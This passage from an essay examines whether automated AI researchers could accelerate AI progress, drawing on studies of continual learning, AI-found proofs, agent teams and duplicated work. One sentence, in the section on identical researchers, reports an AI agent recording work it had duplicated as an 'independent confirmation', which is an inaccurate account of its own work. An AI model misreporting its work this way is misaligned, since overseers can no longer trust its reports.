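A better solution would be continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from experience without losing what it already knows. One approach leaves the model unchanged and has agents save lessons as text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) finds that agents can learn from the feedback their ordinary work produces, and that their stored lessons also help other models. One copy could therefore record a lesson for all the others, though they would still have to read it.

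Saved lessons can also do harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents revise written skills after working on one family of tasks. Retrieving the revised skill for every task can change how well an agent does on unrelated tasks, including kinds it has never seen.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The agents could keep notes and skills from one task to the next, but the models stayed fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 42% of the 600 assignments on the first attempt. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 48%, and it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

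These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. To pass an assignment, an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items, and a failed assignment ended the task, so an agent that learned a lot but missed one item would fail. The exam also had no comparison group of agents that started each task with an empty memory, so the scores can't show how much the notes helped. The exam didn't include newer models such as GPT-6.

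The agent program used to run the models made a large difference. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent but only 17% in OpenClaw. The two programs may differ in more than memory, but some of the difficulty can probably be fixed without training a new model.

The other approach is to update the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, some of which change the weights and some of which change only the instructions or context, using a small model called Qwen3-8B. None of them handled every kind of change:

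- When the model studied tool use, then finance, then biology, a method that rewrites its instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during biology. A method that trains the model to stay close to its earlier self kept all three scores at or above their starting levels.
- When facts in Wikipedia changed, the method that had done so well on the three subjects corrupted the model's other knowledge. Its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.
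- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, handled the changed facts better. But it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback is very noisy.

An AI researcher would face all of these at once, since it has to learn new methods, drop beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and interpret noisy experiments. The study tested only a small model, though, and larger ones may forget less.

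Developers can also train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This causes less forgetting than full retraining but also less learning, according to earlier work cited in *Learning through Discernment* (2026).

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed are more optimistic. According to the description of their Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method they developed. They have a stake in this claim because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. The claim would also need testing on the largest models.

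Continual learning could reduce the advantage of copying. If a million copies each update their own weights, they diverge, and what one learns no longer reaches the rest. The developer would have to combine the updates or collect what the copies learned for the next training run.

Automated researchers may not need human-like learning to be very useful. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but also expects superintelligence by 2030.

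### Learning ideas that no human has written about

A human researcher can often learn a new method from one paper and a few conversations. Today's models learned about the Transformer from an enormous number of tutorials, blog posts and programs that use it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the resulting disadvantage a paradigm tax. AI systems might match human researchers on existing methods, then fall behind them on the methods they invent themselves. A write-up of the new method wouldn't help much, because models need to see an idea used in many contexts. Developers could have AI systems generate those examples, but models often learn less well from such data than from human writing. Developers could also try to make models learn from fewer examples.

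The paradigm tax is another form of the burden of knowledge, because it increases the resources needed to learn each new idea. Copying helps a lot, since a company has to produce the examples only once. If the tax increased the resources needed to learn all knowledge tenfold, full breadth in the earlier illustration would take 200 copies instead of 20, the same as if knowledge were ten times deeper. The harder problem might be the time and computing power it takes to produce good examples.

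Training data also gets harder to improve once AI systems are better than people. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, and turn complex human-built software into training exercises. AI systems that surpassed the best humans would have nobody left to learn from, so they would have to think for longer to produce better demonstrations than any they had seen, or set themselves problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

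Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and data problems make each one 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

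The strongest objection is that much of what forecasters count as software progress may come from better data. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that data is "the real driver of progress". Models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they can't learn its developer's training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up should be harder if those tricks produced most of the progress.

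Forethought accepts that a large share of the measured gains may come from better data. If so, past progress relied partly on human expertise that can't take AI systems much beyond human level, and forecasts based on that progress are too optimistic.

The slowdown might also grow from one step to the next. If data problems made the 12-month step 1.5 times as long, the 6-month step three times as long and the 3-month step six times as long, every step would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought argues that the slowdown should stay roughly constant, because every new paradigm starts without a body of writing about it. This explains why the slowdown would recur, but not why its size would stay the same. Better learning methods could shrink it, as Forethought expects, while more complicated ideas might increase it by requiring more examples.

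Recent results in mathematics favour Forethought. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how quickly they improved at mathematics. One AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in the subject, in 88 hours. It had no human solution to copy, so AI systems can go beyond what people have done even without expert demonstrations.

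Patel expects the same of AI research, because developers can test whether a new method makes training more efficient. But a convincing test may require training a large model, whereas a computer can often check a proof in minutes. AI systems would therefore get far fewer chances to learn from their own attempts.

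## Can one AI system master many specialties and combine them?

One AI system can hold usable knowledge of far more specialties than any person. In 2026, AI models settled well-known open problems in mathematics by applying methods from one specialty to another. But people chose the problems, so there is less evidence that AI systems find such connections without being asked. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI research, where ideas are harder to check.

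In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) compares research to walking down an endless hallway of closed doors. Opening a door takes effort. Most lead to a broom closet, but a few lead to a palace, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Human researchers mostly try doors near their own expertise, and the pivot penalty makes distant doors less promising. A large language model is trained on text about the whole hallway, and asking it about any one door costs very little.

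Jones also describes new ideas as combinations of existing ones, which makes breadth look even more valuable. Someone who knows 100 methods can pair them in 4,950 ways, while a system that knows 10,000 can pair them in about 50 million. If every pair were equally promising and took no effort to try, output would rise with the square of breadth, so m in Jones's model would be about 2. But almost all pairs are useless, so the broader a system's knowledge, the more it needs good judgement about which combinations to try.

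The economics writer Noah Smith is more confident. In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), he writes that AI "annihilates" the burden of knowledge because it can absorb the whole literature and reach the frontier extremely quickly. It can also show human scientists where the frontier is, which would save them some of the work of finding it.

Smith's argument is mostly about acquiring knowledge. But to replace a team of specialists, a system would have to recall knowledge from many fields, use it as well as an expert in each, and notice without a hint that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. A well-read student might be able to do only the first.

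### How much one model can remember

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge language models can store by training them on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many facts the text contained. They reported in 2024 that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, or weight. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured memorization differently and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

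At two bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store two trillion bits. Divided among 100 million scientific papers, that is 20,000 bits each, or roughly 400 words of plain text, which is enough for the main findings of each paper but not the details. If the model stored only 500,000 papers on AI, each paper's share would be several times the full text of a typical paper. Storage therefore shouldn't stop a large model from mastering AI research, although it might stop one from mastering all of science in the same depth.

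Repetition may be a bigger problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and about half that when each appeared 100 times. A new result might appear in just one or two papers. So a model's memory is probably worst for results at the frontier and for obscure results that human specialists have also overlooked.

The model can make up for this by finding and reading papers as it works, but how well that works depends on how reliably it uses long inputs. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions that shared almost no words with the sentence containing the answer. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short texts to 70% on texts of about 24,000 words,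 and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

Those models are old, and I expect current ones to do much better. But the test resembles connecting two fields, since researchers in different fields often describe the same thing in different words. A model that finds a passage only when the wording matches would miss the same connections that specialists miss.

### Using the knowledge like an expert

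When Jones spoke in April 2026, the most successful AI tools for scientific discovery were specialized. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, but neither can do the other's task. General language models can discuss both subjects, but Jones warned that they make mistakes that are hard to catch, especially for people working outside their expertise.

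Jones also pointed out that an exam score of 98% is excellent, but an error in the other 2% can ruin a project. If an argument has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole argument will be correct only about 36% of the time, unless someone catches the errors.

Five weeks after the talk, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program for searching through proof strategies. The number theory in the proof satisfied specialists. Nine mathematicians explain and assess the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of them, Timothy Gowers, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

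General models can do expert work in at least some fields, but they may do worse than specialized models where the answer depends on patterns in a particular kind of data, as in predicting protein shapes. This needn't limit a broad AI researcher much, because a general model can use a specialized model such as AlphaFold as a tool, just as a chemist can.

However, a famous success doesn't show how reliable a model is. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that the result doesn't reflect all the times AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

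### Why did models that knew so much connect so little?

For years the evidence seemed to suggest that AI was bad at combining knowledge from different fields. Patel asked why models that had memorized almost everything people had written hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two facts about symptoms pointed to a cure.

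People do make discoveries by combining knowledge from separate specialties. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have thick blood, and that fish oil makes blood thinner. Medical researchers had published both facts, but in two groups of papers that barely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit.

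The economics blog post *Dwarkesh's Question* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) recalls its author's 2023 joke that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 the author was less sure, and Patel still hadn't heard a good answer.

The joke now looks at least partly right. OpenAI got the unit distance result by giving its model a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Better models surely mattered too. Early chatbots answered quickly, whereas newer models can spend a long time trying different approaches.

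Patel's puzzle isn't completely solved, because a model working on these lists starts with a problem and looks for a method. Swanson didn't start with a question about Raynaud's syndrome or a reason to think about fish oil. Nobody has shown that AI systems are good at noticing connections in this more open-ended way, although a company could imitate it by asking a model about millions of pairs of facts.

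### Number theory in a geometry problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs.

Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better. On the original grid, each point far enough from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 5: four along the grid lines and eight diagonally, because 3² + 4² = 5². If you make the grid five times smaller, those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs at distance 1. With more points, you can choose distances that occur in even more directions. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better as the number of points grows, and most experts agreed.

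Number theorists can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced these with numbers from a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Each system behaves like a grid in many dimensions, and the proof projects a piece of it onto the plane. The number of directions in which points are exactly one unit apart grows with the number of dimensions, fast enough that the number of pairs one unit apart exceeds n by a factor of a fixed power of n, which Erdős thought impossible.

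The construction needs number systems that can get more complicated without their points spreading out too much. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provided the key to constructing them. Number theorists knew this work well, but people working on the geometry problem had little reason to learn it. The improvement is roughly 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The conjecture ruled out virtually any such gain, even one this small.

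The model produced the proof in one attempt, without human help on the mathematics. People had chosen the problem, and afterwards they checked the proof, used another AI tool to improve the presentation, and simplified the argument. Will Sawin, for example, showed that one prime number was enough where the model had used several.

Breadth may be only part of what made the difference. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), Thomas Bloom writes that a human would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something almost everyone believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. Only the last of these is clearly about breadth. The others are more about patience and a willingness to try unpromising ideas.

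Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that those mattered a lot. Tsimerman knew the necessary number theory and had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the complexity grow, but that approach is intimidating, takes a long time and often fails.

Wood's comments are better evidence for breadth. Wood believes that the experts who studied the AI proof could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent a similar amount of time on it. But nobody knew the problem required their expertise, so nobody had a reason to bring them together. In Jones's model, the innovator knows exactly which expertise an idea requires and can recruit it for free. A broad AI system could be most useful when this assumption fails.

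Gowers suspects that the connection was surprising but fairly simple. He judges a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. Here the first two might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize the best known construction. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would take many more. AI systems might therefore have been best at connections that take only a few unusual steps, though Gowers doesn't expect progress to stop there.

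### A method that was almost in place

In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model disproved two conjectures in theoretical computer science. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods took roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers believed that nobody could lower the exponent. The other conjecture made a similar claim about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the best methods took roughly n³ steps for n points.

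The evidence for these beliefs was mostly that many people had tried and failed. Bill Gasarch wrote about them two years earlier in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), but published the piece only after the conjectures were disproved. He had believed both conjectures but regretted that there was no stronger theoretical reason to believe them.

The model lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 using methods from the study of fast matrix multiplication. These gains are too small to matter in practice, but the conjectures had ruled them out.

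This proof built more directly on earlier work than the geometry proof did. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who works on both subjects, had already thought of the approach and tried it with the algebraic structures that matrix multiplication researchers use most. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried a few more and wrote up the failed attempts in 2023. A 1982 paper contained the missing piece. After seeing the model's proof, Vassilevska Williams found that a less powerful Claude model could get the result from two short prompts when given Akmal's notes, the 1982 paper and a paper on related conjectures.

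Human specialists were therefore very close to the answer, and a broad system wasn't strictly necessary. But much of the work was choosing those three documents, which was far easier once Vassilevska Williams had seen the answer.

The proof also shows some weaknesses in how the model used the literature, since it reinvents results that it could have cited and leaves out many relevant references. Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote the proof so that other researchers could follow it, and strengthened the result.

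Sometimes the complete answer has already been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. The announcement was embarrassing, but finding the solutions was useful because it saves researchers from repeating the work.

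It can be hard to tell whether a model has found a connection or remembered one. The unit distance proof didn't properly cite several closely related ideas. Wood notes that readers would assume a human author who left them out didn't know about them, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of the earlier work.

This matters for forecasts because overlooked connections could run out, like other easy discoveries. Litt suspects that many more well-known problems have short, clever solutions, although such cases have historically been rare. AI systems might find many of these solutions quickly and then slow down. New results would keep making new combinations possible, but perhaps more slowly than AI systems used up the old ones.

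### What economic models assume about combining ideas

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through possible combinations. The search has four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. In their model, research productivity is found by multiplying together how well researchers do at each stage, so better AI raises output even if it improves only one stage.

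In their model, AI helps people search, and human judgement remains the scarce input. Judgement includes weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and "an ability to fluidly make analogies." They assume that this will be hard for AI systems for about ten years, but don't rule out that the systems will eventually learn it.

That assumption already looks too cautious for mathematics. It was published in March 2026, and the unit distance proof, which used number theory to generalize a construction from geometry, appeared in May. But humans still chose which problems deserved attention, which is also part of judgement.

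*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI as a way of filling the gaps between things people already know. Suppose researchers know what happens at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, and AI can predict everything in between. If AI can fill only small gaps, the next experiment should be nearby, perhaps at 25 degrees. If it can fill large ones, an experiment at 60 degrees is more useful, because AI can then predict what happens between 20 and 60. So AI with broad coverage encourages people to explore distant areas and speeds up long-run growth, while AI with limited coverage encourages small steps and may hold back the growth of new ideas.

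So far, scientists seem to be using AI to take small steps. An analysis of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues, cited in Oettl (2026), *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI use is associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The threefold difference may partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI. The narrowing may also reflect where people choose to use AI more than what a broad AI system would study if it chose its own topics.

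Filling gaps can be very valuable, as in the unit distance proof, most of whose ingredients already existed. But it may not be enough to produce a completely new theory. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Oettl wrote in April 2026 that current AI could not do this.

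### Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research?

OpenAI argues that connecting distant ideas will be useful in many sciences, and most importantly in AI research itself. Its announcement includes no measurements to support this, but knowledge of several fields does help with some problems in AI research. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues made Transformers much faster with FlashAttention. They noticed that the chips were spending much of their time moving data in and out of memory, and reorganized the calculation to move less of it. Someone who understood only the mathematics of Transformers, or only the chips, would probably have missed this improvement. Diffusion models, a common way of generating images, also use an idea from another field, the physics of how particles spread out.

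A broad AI system could suggest thousands of such combinations, but someone or something has to find the good ones. Mathematicians have an unusually good way to do this, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. An internal Claude model discovered the result in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and according to the website hosting the paper, humans understand only "some parts" of it. But the result also exists in Lean, so people can rely on it before they fully understand it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports.

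The proof checker Lean rejects every invalid proof, but AI researchers have no equivalent for a new training method. They test it on a small model and hope that the result holds for a large one. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 combinations, of which ten are good, and a small experiment passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About 8 good combinations and 50 bad ones will pass, so only about one in seven of those that pass will be worth using.

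Testing is still easier in AI research than in most sciences. Oettl points out that software developers can go through almost every stage of innovation on a computer, while a new drug can need ten years of clinical trials. Breadth should therefore help most with work that has quick, reliable tests, such as making chip code faster, and less with new designs for the largest models.

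## Would large groups of AI researchers avoid the costs of human teams?

Large groups of AI researchers would avoid some of the costs of human teams, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Copies don't have to teach each other their specialties or compete for credit, but they still have to exchange information, catch each other's mistakes and combine their results. When agents have plenty of computing power and a reliable way to score their work, small teams tend to beat the same number of agents working separately. In one experiment, though, a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten.

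### What teamwork costs people

Communication is the most familiar cost. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 10 people have 45 pairs and 100 people have 4,950. Specialists also have to explain their part of the problem to colleagues who know little about it. They have careers to consider too, and those who expect to be in the middle of a long author list may save their best ideas for their own projects.

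Large teams may also do less original work, though researchers disagree about this. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2019) compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. It used the disruption index, which is higher for work that displaces what it drew on. As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one.

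Some of the gap exists because large teams take on different projects, such as huge experiments. But nearly two thirds of it remained in comparisons of papers by the same author, adjusted for content. The pattern is weak evidence about AI research because it was least consistent in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences and the data covered only journals.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the pattern comes mostly from the index. Larger teams cite more papers, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely later authors are to also cite something from that list, which lowers the paper's score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also scored higher on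 a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index calls almost every important paper disruptive. The old index gives negative scores to 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers, which marks them as developmental, meaning that they mainly extended earlier work. The new index gives positive scores to 106 of them. Lin, Yang and Wu also compare papers with equally long reference lists, and find that teams still produce strongly developmental work more often than solo authors do. This is a cleaner test than deleting references, because deletion itself raises a paper's score and larger teams' papers lost more references. But it shows only that teams extend earlier work more often, which doesn't mean they overturn it less often.

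Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, argue that counting only five years of citations favours large teams, because small teams' work can take a decade or more to get attention. This bias can't explain Huang and Xie's result, which holds even with no time limit on citations.

If large teams really are less original, AI researchers might avoid some of the causes. Wu, Wang and Evans suggest that large teams need steady funding and have more to lose from failure, concerns that wouldn't influence copies of a model. They also found that surprising combinations of fields became more common as teams grew to eight or ten people, then less common in larger teams. Combinations of distant ideas seem more likely to be published when a few people know both fields than when the knowledge is spread across a large group, and one AI system could know both.

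### What copies can skip

Copies of one model start with the same background, so a short message can be enough to share an idea. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was too slow to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it much faster. A third then improved the scoring rule. The team beat the best previously published score.

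Agents can also copy each other's work exactly. In one run in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six of eight teammates, none of which had a reputation or rival project to protect, resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes.

Three problems remain. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't follow everything a large team does. It may also accept a teammate's mistake and build on it. And someone has to merge the results, which gets harder the longer agents work apart. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents improved the training of a small language model without seeing each other's work. They found different improvements, but the group couldn't merge their incompatible final versions.

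Human managers could become a bottleneck too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a team of people who each direct AI agents. In the model, the best size for the human team shrinks as the agents improve, because each person produces more work that the others must coordinate with. This result comes from simplified equations, not observations of real companies.

### How many agents are too many?

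Adding agents can easily worsen results if they have to share a small budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could do less. On average, the teams did about as well as one agent, but the results for different tasks ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

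The best result was in financial analysis, where one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. The worst was in a game where players craft objects. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Kim and colleagues considered only the crafting necessary, and the messages between the agents used up budget that they could have used for reasoning.

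Kim and colleagues measured the overhead by counting turns, the rounds in which an agent reasons and responds. Agents that worked separately used 58% more turns in total than a single agent, teams that debated as equals used 263% more, and teams with both a manager and direct communication used 515% more. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the turns. But the average budget was about 4,800 tokens, or a few thousand words, which left little room for both discussion and work. Teams also helped less on tasks that a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the time.

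Park and colleagues gave their agents much more time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. Teams of three that shared notes and files solved as many games as 13 agents working separately, and teams of five solved as many as 33 separate agents did. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Most of the advantage came from a few games, since teams of five only ever solved four of the 25.

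When Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal number of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than a single agent in two games that usually favoured teams. Communication didn't help on a set of computing tasks where the agents couldn't easily tell whether they were making progress.

Another of their experiments comes closer to AI research. The goal was to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written a 1,957-byte program, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The team was behind for about the first hour. Then one agent found a design that reused the same part of the network nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it and begun improving different parts.

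These teams had at most five members. Wang and colleagues tested up to 100 agents, each running a small open model called Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. A scoring program checked every attempt, and only the best one counted. They used the same 100 agents in three ways:

- **100 separate agents.** They quickly stopped gaining much from extra attempts.
- **Ten teams of ten.** They beat the separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, including writing code for AI chips and formal proofs.
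- **One team of 100.** It lost to the ten small teams on all four tasks where they tried it, by 8% to 30%. On all four, it also scored lower than a single team of 64.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best score from N separate attempts:

μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ measures how much the scores vary. Teamwork raises μ. On one machine learning task, the average team of ten scored 79, while the best of ten separate agents scored only 69 on average. Making more attempts raises the second term very slowly, and going from 10 attempts to 10,000 only doubles it. A single giant team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the second term and relies on a higher μ. Ten smaller teams get some benefit from both teamwork and multiple attempts.

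Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each larger size. The forum's index showed the biggest teams only the newest and unread posts, so some of the decline could come from the forum, and a team of 100 might do better with a different design.

Adding a manager doesn't reliably help. In three tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, managed teams did worse than both teams of equals and agents working separately, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. However, Kim and colleagues found that managers limited the spread of errors. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues' scoring program already caught bad solutions. A manager could be more useful in research where a convincing test takes weeks.

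Beyond a certain size, larger teams also use more tokens per agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose. The measure leaves out quality, so eight agents may not have built the best applications.

Some limits on teams come from the individual agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew, whether they worked alone or together. On one programming problem, a team of four that had stopped improving gained only 1.4% from another 30 attempts per agent. When the agents deleted everything except their best solution and restarted from it, they gained 9.2% and spent less. So sharing every note isn't always an advantage,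 even when copying takes no effort.

Tan and colleagues also found that four separate agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model when the four together spent as much as the one. Running agents in parallel would still speed up research if the four matched the single agent's result in a quarter of the time.

### Why identical researchers are a special problem

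Different educations lead human researchers to different ideas. In Jones's model, innovators choose different points on the circle of knowledge, partly to avoid crowding. AI copies that all know the whole circle have no such reason to start in different places.

Suppose 100 researchers each choose one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. Together they will try about 63 different ideas. If they are instead copies of a model that chooses from the same ten ideas 90% of the time, they will try only about 19, even though every copy has access to all 100.

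Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar case, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did AI safety research, looking for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week of work. The copies scored 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

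Anthropic had given each copy a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. Without those suggestions, the copies all settled quickly on similar ideas and scored just under 0.7. That is still far better than the human result, so a lack of variety didn't make the group useless. (When Anthropic tried the best method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.)

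In *AutoScientists*, five of the six separate agents found the same first improvement within two experiments each. The group spent about a third of its budget on duplicated work.

Shared notes don't necessarily prevent duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared a log while rewriting a piece of software. Within 13 minutes, both had built the same two features. In one case, the second agent had read the log at the start of its session, before the first had submitted anything, and didn't check it again. It then recorded its duplicate as an independent confirmation.

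Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulate how a lack of variety could slow a whole research community. An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all approach problems the same way. Each of 100 simulated scientists has a research strategy of 20 yes-or-no choices. They can experiment with the choices they understand, copy a successful colleague, or ask an AI system about ten of them. The AI always recommends whatever the most successful scientist is doing.

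This advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. It improved the final results only if the AI's ten choices were largely unrelated to the other ten, and mainly when scientists didn't ask too often. Otherwise, communities often settled on a decent strategy too early, or wasted time on advice that didn't suit them. Scientists who understood 15 of the choices often did better at first but ended up worse off than without AI, because they could have explored more on their own. That is a bad sign for broad AI researchers that all copy the current leader. But the simulated scientists start with different strategies and expertise, so the simulation doesn't directly show what copies of one model would do.

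Advice that took account of each scientist's other choices worked much better, and could increase variety if the scientists didn't use it too often. An AI company could do something similar by giving its agents different starting points or having them claim projects. Park and colleagues required each agent to reserve a numbered folder and declare an approach that no other agent had claimed.

Hao and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers and linked AI use to a 4.6% narrower range of topics. This is only indirect evidence about AI copies, because the researchers were people who chose their own topics. Copies could narrow research much more if nobody assigned them different problems, or broaden it if somebody did.

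A company could also train several different models, but it would have to pay to train each one. Mixing existing models may not help much. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a manager did worse than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams without a manager did slightly better.

### What this means for λ

Duplication lowers λ only if the share of work it wastes grows with the workforce. If a third of all work is wasted at every size, doubling the workforce still doubles the useful work, and λ stays at 1. For example, the six agents in *AutoScientists* did roughly the useful work of four. If every sixfold increase in agents produced only four times as much useful work, λ would be about 0.77.

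Nobody has measured λ for automated AI researchers, but small differences in it matter a lot. Suppose better software lets a company run 100 times as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.7, research speeds up about 25 times. If λ is 0.4, it speeds up only about 6 times. To get a 25-fold speedup, the company would then need over 3,000 times as many researchers as it started with.

The lower λ therefore makes research about four times slower at this size. In the earlier example, where m was 0.5, a researcher who knew the whole field produced about 3.2 times as much as one who knew a tenth of it. So if replacing varied specialists with identical generalists lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.4, the company would lose more from duplication than it gained from breadth. With 10,000 times as many researchers, the lower λ would make research 16 times slower.

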